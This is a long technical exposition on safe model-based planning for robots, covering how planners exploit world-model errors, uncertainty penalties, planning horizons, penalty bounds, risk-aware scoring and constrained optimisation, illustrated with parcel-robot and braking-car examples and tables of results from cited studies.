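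Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) report in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* that optimising a trajectory through a learned model often exploits the model's inaccuracies. To counter this, they train a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data, on the same trajectories as the world model. The network changes unfamiliar trajectories much more than familiar ones, so it can steer the optimiser back towards familiar plans. This improved planning both with and without gradients, which suggests that the exploitation isn't limited to one kind of search.

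Gradients might still make this worse, since they point directly towards whatever raises the predicted score. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) looked for this effect in a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. Each episode ended at the first violation. Younger's planner runs a small MPPI search, then uses gradients to refine the result, repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem close to the current plan. The comparison included CEM, MPPI and the gradient method without the initial MPPI search.

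For each plan the robot carried out, Younger compared the predicted return (the total discounted reward) with the actual return. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 when the planner looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. For scale, reaching a goal earned a bonus of 1. The combined planner overestimated returns by about as much as the samplers did at every horizon, so Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model's errors more than they did.

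The planners may still have been exploiting the model. They all maximised the same predicted return, so selection could have inflated their predictions by similar amounts. Some of the excess was expected anyway, because Younger had deliberately fitted the value function to the better outcomes in the data. Separating the two causes would also require measuring the excess for plans that weren't chosen for their high scores.

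The results on safety are more encouraging. One of Younger's networks predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners use it to check whether a plan approaches a hazard too closely or too quickly. With a safety margin of at least 10 centimetres, 93 to 98 per cent of each planner's violations followed a plan that had failed this check. Most violations therefore happened because the robot had no acceptable plan and no fallback policy, which is a different problem from the planner's attraction to model errors. After a plan that passed, the combined planner had a violation within the planning horizon on about 4 steps in 10,000, compared with 3 in 100 after a plan that failed.

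That is far better than we would expect from the calculation with 500 independent errors, and the conditions help to explain why. The model's training data included real violations. All the predictions came from the same few networks, so their errors probably overlapped a great deal. The margin also kept small errors from letting an unsafe plan through. On the easier of two tasks, the combined planner failed in 57 per cent of episodes with no margin and in 7 per cent with a margin of half a metre. But a margin has to leave room for a safe route. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, the failure rate fell from 37 to 13 per cent with a small margin, then rose to 43 per cent at half a metre.

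Younger also gave the samplers 128 times as many sequences. On the easier task, CEM's violation rate rose from 18 to 26 per cent and MPPI's from 23 to 24. On the harder task the rates hardly changed. One would expect a rise if a wider search finds more errors, but each rate comes from only 120 episodes, so chance could easily explain it.

### Penalising disagreement

The main remedy is to keep the planner away from plans that the world model can't predict well. The usual warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models. The models learn to make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but nothing forces them to agree where there is none, so a wide spread suggests that the prediction is unreliable. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* uses this spread to estimate where a world model's reliable predictions end.

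The planner can reject any plan on which the models disagree too much, or it can lower the plan's score by $\lambda$ times the disagreement. This penalty is the exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

In the example with 1,000 plans of each kind, the best bank route had an average score of 7.0 and the best detour had 2.3. Suppose the total disagreement over a plan equals the standard deviation of its error, and $\lambda$ is 2. The penalty lowers the bank route's score by 8, to −1.0, and the detour's by only 0.2, so the robot takes the detour. But if the models' disagreement about the bank is only a quarter of the true error, the bank route loses 2 instead of 8, and the robot takes it with a score of 5.0. The penalty therefore works only if the disagreement is a reasonable estimate of the models' error.

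### When the models agree and are wrong

As with the reward model's ensemble, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. In the braking example, five models could each fit a straight line to a slightly different selection of the records. Because they all use a straight line, all five would predict a stopping distance of about 2 metres at full speed. There would be almost no disagreement, and the planner would drive towards the ditch.

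Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a more surprising version of this in recurrent state-space models, the kind of latent world model that PlaNet uses. They trained the models on four simulated movement tasks and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five extra networks. They then started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the error in the predicted body positions.

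In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states. The position error kept growing in both kinds of rollout. The rollouts appeared to drift back towards parts of the latent space that the training data covered well, even though the real body would not have gone there. The networks' predictions agreed because the imagined situation had become familiar. The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the agent had been doing well in the familiar states.

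For the parcel robot, a simulated drive onto the unknown bank would therefore return to ordinary grass after a few steps and continue towards the delivery point. Disagreement would be high for only the first few steps. If the planner averaged it over 50 steps, the result might be too low to change which plan it chose.

Berger and colleagues saw a different pattern in a model that predicts a few physical measurements instead of a latent state. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement stayed high, so the safeguard would probably have worked. So evidence that disagreement is useful in simple models doesn't necessarily apply to models that learn from images. The researchers describe their evidence for the drift as observational because it relies partly on two-dimensional plots of the latent space. A trained policy chose the actions in these rollouts. A planner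 that searched for high predicted reward might find such errors more often, but they didn't test that.

### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not measure danger. The robot may be unable to predict how its wheels will skid on loose gravel in an empty car park, where skidding does no harm, but able to predict confidently that a smooth ramp leads into the ditch. If it avoids only uncertainty, it will prefer the ramp to the gravel.

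*Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) distinguishes risk from uncertainty for robots whose view is blocked by the objects they are moving. It defines risk as the expected collision cost and uncertainty as the variance of that cost. The robot acts to avoid a collision when risk is high and to get a better view when uncertainty is high.

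Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested what happens when a planner uses uncertainty as its safety signal. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the survey of safe world models.) The experiments, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, used a simulated robot in a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot measured distances with 32 laser beams (lidar) but couldn't directly observe how the obstacles were moving. Its planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each. It scored each sequence by how close it ended to the goal, with a small penalty for large actions and one optional penalty for risk.

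Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between ensemble disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang attributes the weak correlation to obstacles becoming predictable once the robot has seen them. Disagreement was highest in open areas where the model had little data, so penalising it could push the robot out of harmless open space and into narrow gaps.

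Wang compared this penalty with three others. The first used the shortest distance from the robot's predicted positions to any obstacle, as the lidar would measure it. The second used the time until that distance became too small. The third used a *feedback model*, a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict whether the next step would end in a collision. The world model and planner were the same for all four penalties. Each collision rate below comes from 200 episodes.

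| Penalty weight | Disagreement | Feedback model | Time to collision | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The feedback model cut the collision rate from 26 to 14 per cent, a reduction of a little less than half, not the order of magnitude that Wang claims. The rate was also much lower than the 34 per cent with the strongest disagreement penalty, and that difference was highly significant. The evidence that penalising disagreement is worse than using no penalty is weaker. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points, and the reported significance test compares the disagreement penalty with the feedback model, not with the planner that had no penalty.

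The two best signals needed a sensor that could detect the danger directly. Lidar can measure the distance to a wall, but it may not show that grass is slippery. The feedback model is easier to adapt to other dangers, but it learns from real collisions. For the parcel robot, somebody would have to supply records of real falls, which planning was supposed to avoid. A reward model trained on imagined falls needs no accidents, but it would score a plan as safe if the world model failed to predict the fall.

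A more accurate world model didn't solve Wang's problem either. The robot collided in 12 per cent of episodes with the best of four models and 14 per cent with the worst, although the best had half the prediction error. Wang suggests that much of the error came from hidden factors, such as obstacle movement, that affect all candidate plans similarly. As in the earlier calculation, a shared error doesn't change the plans' ranking. Average prediction error therefore matters less for choosing a plan than whether the model correctly predicts the differences between plans.

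Wang limits these conclusions to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change to a safe path can cause a collision. In simpler settings, where the robot sees the whole state and its movements are smooth, disagreement penalties behave more sensibly. When Wang's planner used the disagreement penalty, nothing else in its score discouraged a predicted collision.

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* extends TD-MPC2 with a planner that penalises predicted safety violations and model uncertainty separately. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026), a robot calculates collision risk from a predicted distribution, so an unsafe path can appear safe if the predicted variance is too small, and a safe path can appear dangerous if it is too large. The method therefore adds a training signal for the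 collision risk itself, which may help reduce these errors.

### The case for using uncertainty

The strongest evidence that uncertainty can improve safety comes from UNISafe, a safety filter introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. When UNISafe rejects another controller's proposed action, it substitutes one that appears safer.

The paper illustrates the problem with a simulated car and two forbidden areas, one of which the car never enters in the training data. When the world model simulates a drive into that area, the car reappears somewhere safe. A filter that checks only the predicted state will not detect the error, because the state after the jump is ordinary.

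UNISafe therefore measures how uncertain the model is about each transition, given both the current state and the action. It tries to isolate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and would remain however much data the robot had. It then combines uncertainty with a classifier that recognises known kinds of failure:

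$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\bar u - u)\}$$

The classifier's output $\ell(z)$ is negative when the latent state $z$ looks like a failure. The second term is negative when the uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit $\bar u$, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. A state counts as a failure if either term is negative. UNISafe then uses the world model to learn which states lead to failures and which actions avoid them, so it can intervene before the robot reaches a failure state.

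This design offers some protection against the kind of error that Berger and colleagues found. UNISafe tracks the worst moment in the imagined future, so a brief spike in uncertainty still counts after the simulated robot returns to familiar states. The design doesn't help if the models agree when the prediction goes wrong.

To set the limit, the researchers measured uncertainty on familiar trajectories kept out of training and chose a value that familiar transitions would rarely exceed. This method, *conformal prediction*, bounds how often UNISafe flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. It doesn't guarantee that UNISafe will detect every unfamiliar transition.

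In one test, the car's model was trained on 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. UNISafe recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked unusual, and ignored the action, recognised 56 per cent. The limit also had to be about right. When the researchers raised it by 0.3, UNISafe recognised only 43 per cent.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts by the same kind of controller that the filters had to supervise. The test then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

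| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe (both) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Using both signals prevented more failures than using either alone. This is consistent with Wang's results, because UNISafe relies on the classifier, not uncertainty, to detect dangers that the model can already predict. Uncertainty covers some of the cases in which the classifier's output depends on an unreliable prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the uncertainty-only filter's world model was also trained on less varied data.

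UNISafe's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than that of the filter for known failures, but seven points more of its attempts ran out of time because the extra safety made the robot more cautious. A version that didn't distinguish lack of data from ordinary randomness reduced failures slightly further, to 18 per cent, but succeeded in only 54 per cent of attempts because it treated too many harmless actions as dangerous.

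The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to remove a block from a tower and place it on top without knocking the tower down. They trained the world model on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which were failures. When a person controlled the arm remotely, UNISafe allowed careful movements but corrected erratic ones before the tower fell. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty.

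These tests show that uncertainty estimates can prevent real failures in a system that learns from images. However, the classifier relied on recorded failures, and UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the simulated attempts. The researchers warn that the model's prediction can be wrong even when a transition is familiar. Their ensemble is also separate from the world model it monitors, so it may not reflect everything the world model has failed to learn.

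## When accurate models still lead to unsafe states: horizon, scoring and search

The robot can still end up in the ditch even if the reward model scores every state as the user would and the world model predicts every step correctly. This can happen because the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, weighs a fall against an early delivery, and compares only some of the possible plans. The fourth condition of the case for planning concerns these choices, which better models alone don't correct.

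### How far ahead the planner has to look

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 4 seconds and $20^2/(2\times 5)=40$ metres to stop. If it is still at full speed with less than 40 metres left, it is in an irrecoverable state. The planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds and has a perfect world model. Its scoring gives a collision a very large penalty and otherwise rewards speed.

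With a 10-step horizon, the planner simulates one second, in which the car covers at most 20 metres. No simulated plan reaches the wall until the car is within 20 metres of it, and by then the car should have been braking for some time.

With a 20-step horizon, the car covers up to 40 metres in simulation, so the planner doesn't predict a collision until the moment the car must start braking to stop in time. But the planner also simulates driving on for 1.9 seconds and then braking. That plan covers slightly less than 40 metres, so it contains no collision and scores better than braking now. The car drives on for one step, plans again, and keeps putting off braking in this way until the wall is 30 metres away. At that distance, only full braking for the whole two seconds avoids a collision in simulation. The car then brakes, but hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

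With a horizon of $T$ seconds, where $T$ is at most 4, the planner does not brake until the wall is about $20T-2.5T^2$ metres away. The car then hits the wall at about $20-5T$ metres per second, the speed it still has when the simulation ends.

| Horizon | Distance at which the car brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 20 steps | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 30 steps | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
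| 41 steps | 40 m | No impact |

The planner needs 41 steps because it has to check the first action and the 40 steps of braking that might follow. If driving on for one more step would make the state irrecoverable, every continuation hits the wall within the next 40 steps, so every 41-step plan that starts this way contains a collision. With 40 steps, the simulation can end one step before the car would have stopped, so the car may still touch the wall at up to 0.5 metres per second.

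A longer horizon takes more computing time. Younger's combined planner took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision when it looked 10 steps ahead, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds at 20 or 30 steps. In 2.2 seconds, the car in the example would travel 44 metres, more than its stopping distance. All of Younger's planners were safer with the longer horizons, but each horizon had its own world model, so the horizon may not explain the improvement.

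With a learned model, a long horizon also gives prediction errors more time to grow. Chua and colleagues found that PETS still performed fairly well when the horizon was too long. Its simulated trajectories spread apart over time, so distant rewards have less influence on the choice of action. Planners that simulated only one predicted future performed poorly.

Designers can use a shorter horizon if the score accounts for irrecoverable states. Looking one step ahead is enough if the score treats the car as unsafe whenever $v^2/10$ exceeds its distance from the wall, where $v$ is its speed. But designers have to know that formula or train a value function to learn an equivalent. A safety margin is a cruder solution. If designers label the last 10 metres before the wall as unsafe, the planner with a 20-step horizon starts braking 40 metres from the wall and stops just in time, as long as it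 keeps braking inside the margin.

The same problem affects planners designed to stay where data is plentiful. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) considers a planner that requires each of the next $H$ states to lie in a well-visited region. For any $H$, the paper constructs a case in which the agent leaves the region at step $H+1$, even though the planner has exact models of the dynamics and the data distribution. The paper proposes a measure of familiarity that also accounts for the agent's future states, so that a planner with any horizon can stay in reasonably familiar regions.

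### How large the penalty has to be

The braking example assumed an enormous penalty. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty an agent needs. They assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does. In the braking example, $H^*$ is 40. Their agent receives a reward of $-C$ on every step after a violation, forever. They prove that its best action is always safe if

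$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for one step. Their difference is the most that a dangerous action can gain per step over a safe one. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less, and dividing by $\gamma^{H^*}$ compensates for the delay before the violation. The last term reduces the required penalty because after a violation the agent also loses the ordinary reward it would otherwise have received.

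The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, the safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever, because a safe state always offers some way to avoid a violation. Adding up the discounted rewards and multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ gives the condition

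$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C$$

which rearranges to the bound on $C$.

The proof appears to be off by one step, because an unsafe action may take the agent into an irrecoverable state and the violation may come another $H^*$ steps later. To be certain, one should therefore use $H^*+1$, for the same reason that the car's planner needs 41 steps. The correction is small unless the discount is steep.

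With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the published bound requires the penalty $C$ to be above 0.11 when $H^*$ is 10 and above 0.49 when it is 40. These small values add up because the agent receives the penalty on every step after a crash. Discounted to the moment of the crash, a penalty of 0.49 per step totals about 49, roughly half of what the agent could earn by collecting the maximum reward forever.

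The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. Suppose the parcel robot drives so far from its charger that it can't get back, and its battery runs out on a road 1,000 steps later. The bound then requires a penalty of about 23,000 per step. If the delay could be arbitrarily long, no finite penalty would be large enough, so the theorem needs a fixed $H^*$.

The theorem also assumes that each action has one definite result. The paper's appendix sketches a version for random results, which counts an action as safe if its lowest achievable risk of ever causing a violation is below $p$. Any other action must have a probability of at least $q$ of causing a violation within $H$ steps. The argument then works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. But the appendix notes that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so with non-negative rewards no penalty satisfies the condition. A penalty can't reliably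 separate an action just below the risk limit from one just above it if the riskier action earns more.

Thomas and colleagues tested a practical algorithm, SMBPO, on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, the half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. Each episode ended at the first violation, which was a fall or, for the half-cheetah, its head touching the ground. SMBPO calculated the penalty from the formula, using the highest and lowest rewards it had observed so far. It simulated 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5.

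SMBPO matched or exceeded the reward of four model-free algorithms designed for safety, with a fraction of their violations. Without a penalty, SMBPO also learned quickly but had more violations. In a separate test with fixed penalties, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning. Each result is an average over five runs.

These results support using a penalty, but violations did not fall to zero. $H^*$ was unknown for these robots, and the world model was learned. SMBPO also trains a policy and a value function, so it acts on estimates of the best action instead of the exact values in the theorem.

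A pure planner has no trained policy to get wrong, but it needs a slightly different condition because it adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps. Suppose it scores $N$ steps without discounting, $N$ is at least $H^*+1$, and each step in an unsafe state costs $P$. Every plan with an unsafe first action then contains at least one violation, so it scores at most $(N-1)r_{\max}-P$. A plan without violations scores at least $N r_{\min}$. The planner will therefore choose a safe action if its search finds the best plan and

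$$P > (N-1)\,r_{\max} - N\,r_{\min}$$

For the car, with 41 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty has to be greater than 40. The planner then also has a safe action at the next step, so the same argument applies each time it plans.

### What a fall is worth

Reddy and colleagues chose different rewards for their two ReQueST planning tasks. In the navigation task, the reward was 1 for a good state and −10 for an unsafe state, to encourage the agent to avoid the trap. In Car Racing, it was 10 for a good state and −1 for an unsafe state, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. The Car Racing rewards are reasonable for a game in which "unsafe" means driving on grass, but they would be a bad choice for the parcel robot.

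In the earlier two-route example, the robot can reach the goal on the second step by going through the ditch or on the fourth step by taking a detour. Over five steps, the navigation rewards give the ditch route −6 and the detour 2. The Car Racing rewards give the ditch route $-1+4\times 10=39$ and the detour $2\times 10=20$, so the robot drives into the ditch even though both models are correct and the planner predicts the fall.

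The ditch route gets the robot to the goal two steps earlier, which is worth 20, and the fall costs 1. In general, if the dangerous route saves $n$ steps, each step at the goal earns $R$, and the fall costs $P$, the robot prefers the ditch when

$$nR > P$$

This rule assumes that both routes reach the goal within the planning horizon. If only the dangerous route does, $n$ is the number of steps the agent spends at the goal before the horizon ends.

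A longer horizon can therefore make the robot less safe. Suppose the detour takes 12 steps longer than the ditch route, and the robot uses the navigation rewards. With a 10-step horizon, the ditch route scores −1, so the robot stands still. With a 12-step horizon, the ditch route scores 1 and the detour is still too long to reach the goal, so the robot drives into the ditch. With a horizon long enough for both routes, it still prefers the ditch, because saving 12 steps is worth more than the penalty of 10.

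ReQueST's navigation agent looked 500 steps ahead and still avoided the trap with a penalty of only 10 per step inside it, probably because of the task's geometry. The trap is roughly circular. If crossing the middle takes 20 steps, the agent loses 200, while going round the edge adds at most about 11 steps and loses at most 11. With the Car Racing rewards, the agent would lose 20 by crossing and up to 110 by going round, so it could prefer to go straight through.

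*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (Yin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers deliberately used weights that tended to make a simulated racing car crash, and added random disturbances. Every version of the MPPI planner compared 10,000 trajectories per decision. The ordinary version had a crash rate of 46 per cent. An idealized version, in which the car's next state always matched the prediction, still had a crash rate of 31 per cent, so perfect prediction prevented only about a third of the crashes.

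Their planner, Shield-MPPI, reduced the crash rate to 2 per cent, although its predictions did not account for the disturbances. It penalises plans in which the car approaches the edge of the track too quickly, then adjusts the chosen plan to reduce any remaining violation of that limit. The penalty applies before the car leaves the track, so it gives the planner an earlier warning than a collision penalty would.

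The effect of the collision penalty varies between planners. In *Towards Efficient MPPI Trajectory Generation with Unscented Guidance* (2023), reducing the penalty lowered ordinary MPPI's success rate from 78 to 72 per cent but made no significant difference to the paper's own method, which takes risk into account when scoring trajectories.

With any finite penalty for falling, the planner will accept a fall if it gains enough reward. If the penalty is 10 and each step at the goal earns 1, it will accept a fall to gain more than 10 extra steps there. A company might accept that tradeoff when a fall only dents the robot, but hardly anyone would accept it when a fall injures someone, which is one reason to use constraints instead of penalties.

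### Averages that hide a danger

Even a large penalty can fail to deter the planner if it averages the possible outcomes before scoring them. Suppose the parcel robot has to cross an icy bridge with a ditch on each side. The middle of the bridge is position 0, and the ditches are at −1 and +1. If the robot crosses fast, it always slips into one of the ditches, with an equal chance of either. Its average position is 0, so a planner that simulates only the expected state predicts that the robot will stay in the middle of the bridge and applies no penalty.

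ReQueST's decision rule, described earlier, has this weakness.

To compare other ways of scoring, suppose a successful fast crossing scores 2, a successful slow crossing scores 1, and a fall scores −10. When crossing slowly, the robot stays in the middle 95 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. It can also wait, which is safe and scores 0.

| Action | Score of the average state | Average reward | Worst case |
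|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Cross slowly | 1 | 0.45 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that scores the average of the predicted states crosses fast and always falls. A planner that averages the reward over those states crosses slowly, and one that scores the worst case waits.

Planners usually score a plan by its average reward, which allows some risk. With these rewards, the planner will cross slowly as long as the chance of a fall is below 1 in 11. If that chance is 5 per cent, the robot has a 64 per cent chance of falling at least once in 20 crossings. Scoring by the worst case avoids this risk, but if every crossing has even a tiny chance of a fall, the robot never delivers a parcel. Thomas and colleagues had a similar problem with worst-case scoring across several world models. Their theorem uses the most pessimistic prediction, but their practical algorithm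 averages the predictions because that worked better, probably because pessimism made the agent too cautious to explore.

*Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) shows that a planner loses nothing by scoring the average state in one special case, when the value function is linear in the features that describe a state. On the bridge, no linear function of position can work, because one that gives both ditches −10 also gives the middle −10. Predicting the robot's distance from the middle instead of its position solves the problem. The fast crossing then has an average distance of 1, which correctly places the robot in a ditch.

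The average state can also conceal which action the robot should take next. A robot that has slipped to either side should steer back toward the middle, but the average of a left slip and a right slip is a robot already in the middle, which should go straight. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows a related failure in stochastic environments, where an agent with a linear value function can use expected states to learn the values of states but not the values of actions.

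Planners can instead sample possible futures, but a small sample may miss an unlikely danger. PETS simulates each plan 20 times. If each simulation has an independent 5 per cent chance of a fall, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them includes one. If the risk is 1 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent. PlaNet samples a single trajectory per plan, so a plan with a 50 per cent risk of a fall looks safe half the time. A planner that compares 1,000 such plans will find about 500 that appear safe and pick one of them. The same selection effect makes planners exploit model errors, but here it occurs with a correct model.

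*Chance-Constrained Information-Theoretic Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Safety Shielding* (Yin, Tsiotras and Berntorp, 2024) describes a compromise between planning for the average case and planning for the worst case. The planner simulates each plan many times to estimate the average state and the spread around it. It penalizes a plan if the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation crosses a safety limit. For an allowed risk of 5 per cent at each limit, the multiple is 1.64 if the results follow a normal distribution. If the distribution is unknown, 4.36 is a safe choice.

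Suppose the bridge extends half a metre to each side of the middle and the ditches are one metre from it. The fast crossing has a standard deviation of 1 metre, so both multiples rule it out. For the slow crossing, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 metres, the smaller multiple gives a distance of 0.37 metres, which is still on the bridge, and the larger gives 0.97 metres, which is not. The slow crossing has a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall on each side, so the larger multiple rules out a plan that meets the 5 per cent limit. The smaller multiple correctly accepts this plan, but it could underestimate the risk for a distribution with more extreme results.

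### Safe plans that the search doesn't find

Even with a long enough horizon and a suitable score, a planner can fail because it never tries the safe plan. With 40 metres left, the car's only safe plan is to brake for 40 steps in a row. A planner that randomly chooses between braking and coasting at each step has a one in $2^{40}$ chance of generating this plan, or about one in a trillion.

Safe plans are much easier to find when the car is farther from the wall. At 61 metres, about half of all random 41-step plans avoid the wall until the simulation ends. At 50 metres, only one or two in 1,000 do, so a planner that tries a few hundred random plans may find no safe one, even though the car still has 10 metres to spare. The designers could easily prevent this by always including full braking among the candidates, but they would need to know beforehand that braking is the safe response.

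Methods that refine their guesses, such as CEM and MPPI, need far fewer samples than random search, but their results depend on the initial guess. Yin and colleagues note in the Shield-MPPI paper that MPPI becomes essentially a local search when computation is limited. If none of its sampled trajectories is safe, the plan it builds from them may be unsafe too.

In tests of a simulated racing car with very few samples and short horizons, the collision rate fell as the number of samples or the horizon increased, for ordinary MPPI and for both versions with the added safety penalty. The full Shield-MPPI method had no collisions with only 50 samples and a horizon of about 1.5 seconds. Its final adjustment to the plan helped most when the samples were few and the horizon short, which suggests it was compensating for a weak search.

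By contrast, Younger gave two samplers 128 times as many sequences and found no reduction in violations. The two results are compatible because the budgets were very different. Even with the smaller budget, Younger's samplers tried 512 sequences in each of six rounds, which may have been enough to find most of the safe plans because each action consisted of only two numbers. Extra samples help when the search is missing safe plans, but not when none exists or when the model wrongly scores an unsafe plan as safe.

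Younger also found clearer evidence that the planner's starting point matters. The gradient-based planner normally refines either its previous plan or one from a small MPPI search, whichever is better. In 240 matched pairs of episodes, it had a violation in 58 per cent of episodes when it could start only from its previous plan, compared with 21 per cent when it also had the MPPI plan. Both versions used the same learned models and objective, so the difference came from the search, although model errors may have contributed to violations in both.

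When a sampler finds no safe plan, there may be none, or it may have tried too few. If Younger's gradient-based planner settles on a plan that still breaks the safety rule in the model, there is probably no safe plan close by, although there may be one further away. On the harder task, the planner settled on such a plan on almost none of the steps with no safety margin and on 26 per cent with a margin of half a metre, where violations were most common.

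## Hard constraints, fallback policies and guarantees

Designers often can't be sure that the models and the planner will keep the robot out of the ditch, so they can add a constraint that stops the planner from accepting a fall in exchange for a quicker delivery. They can also add a fallback policy, a controller they believe to be safe, which takes over when the planner finds no acceptable plan. Under further assumptions, a planner with both can come with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

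### A separate budget for harm

A constrained decision problem has two scores instead of one. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and a separate *cost* measures harm, such as 1 for every step the robot spends in the ditch. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

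Here $\pi$ is any rule for choosing actions, so it can be a planner or a trained policy. The sums run over one episode.

When falls and deliveries are scored separately, the reward for a delivery can't make up for a fall. In the two-route example with the Car Racing rewards, the route through the ditch scored 39 and the detour 20. With a budget of 0, the robot has to take the detour even if a quick delivery is worth a thousand times more.

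A budget above 0 limits only the average. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can respect such a limit and still have large and frequent violations. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, use a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps in some of their tests. If each step in a hazard counts as 1 towards the budget, an agent can meet this limit by spending 25 steps of every episode in a hazard, or by staying safe for 39 episodes and spending the whole of the fortieth in a hazard.

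A small budget limits how often violations happen. If every fall costs at least 1 and the budget is 0.05, the chance of a fall in any one episode is at most 5 per cent. The robot could still fall on about 50 of its next 1,000 deliveries. Only a budget of 0 rules out falls entirely, because costs are never negative, so any chance of a fall would push the average cost above 0.

A ban can itself be strict or loose. Some planners require each step to be safe with a probability of, say, 99 per cent. If the risks are independent, a robot that only just meets this requirement has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation. Koller and colleagues instead set a limit for the whole run:

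$$\Pr\big[\text{the system is safe at every step } t\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the robot has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever entering the ditch, however long it operates.

### Discarding plans that look unsafe

The most direct way to constrain a planner is to predict the cost of each plan and throw away the plans that look unsafe. Paolo and colleagues did this in Guided Safe Shooting (GuSS). GuSS acts at random for one episode, trains a world model on the data, and uses that model to plan in the next episode. After each episode, it retrains the model on all the data so far. The designers supply the reward and cost functions, so GuSS only has to learn how the system moves.

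Its simplest planner tries 100 random sequences of ten actions at each step and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, using predicted reward only to break ties. It therefore always chooses a slightly safer plan over a much more rewarding one. But it has no fallback policy, so if all 100 sequences contain a predicted violation, it still carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Two other versions use MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that keeps a collection of varied solutions and makes new ones by altering them at random. Each solution is a tiny neural network that chooses actions inside the world model. The planner starts with an empty collection at every decision, so these networks are part of the search and not a trained policy. One version alters only networks with no predicted cost, and adds random ones if there are too few. The other also alters networks with a good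 tradeoff between cost and reward, so it can use earlier results even when few safe networks exist.

Paolo and colleagues tested GuSS on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent used a motor to swing a pendulum upright and had to avoid angles between 20 and 30 degrees. In the second, it controlled an Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor at one joint. Raising the tip higher earned more reward, but any height above 3 was unsafe, so the constraint opposed the reward. The table shows the average share of unsafe time steps over training and the Acrobot's average reward per step late in training. RCEM is an earlier planner with safety constraints.

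| Method | Unsafe steps, pendulum | Unsafe steps, Acrobot | Reward, Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuSS, random search | 0.35% | 1.1% | 1.35 |
| GuSS, MAP-Elites (zero-cost only) | 0.63% | 1.1% | 1.64 |
| RCEM | 0.63% | 2.0% | 1.68 |
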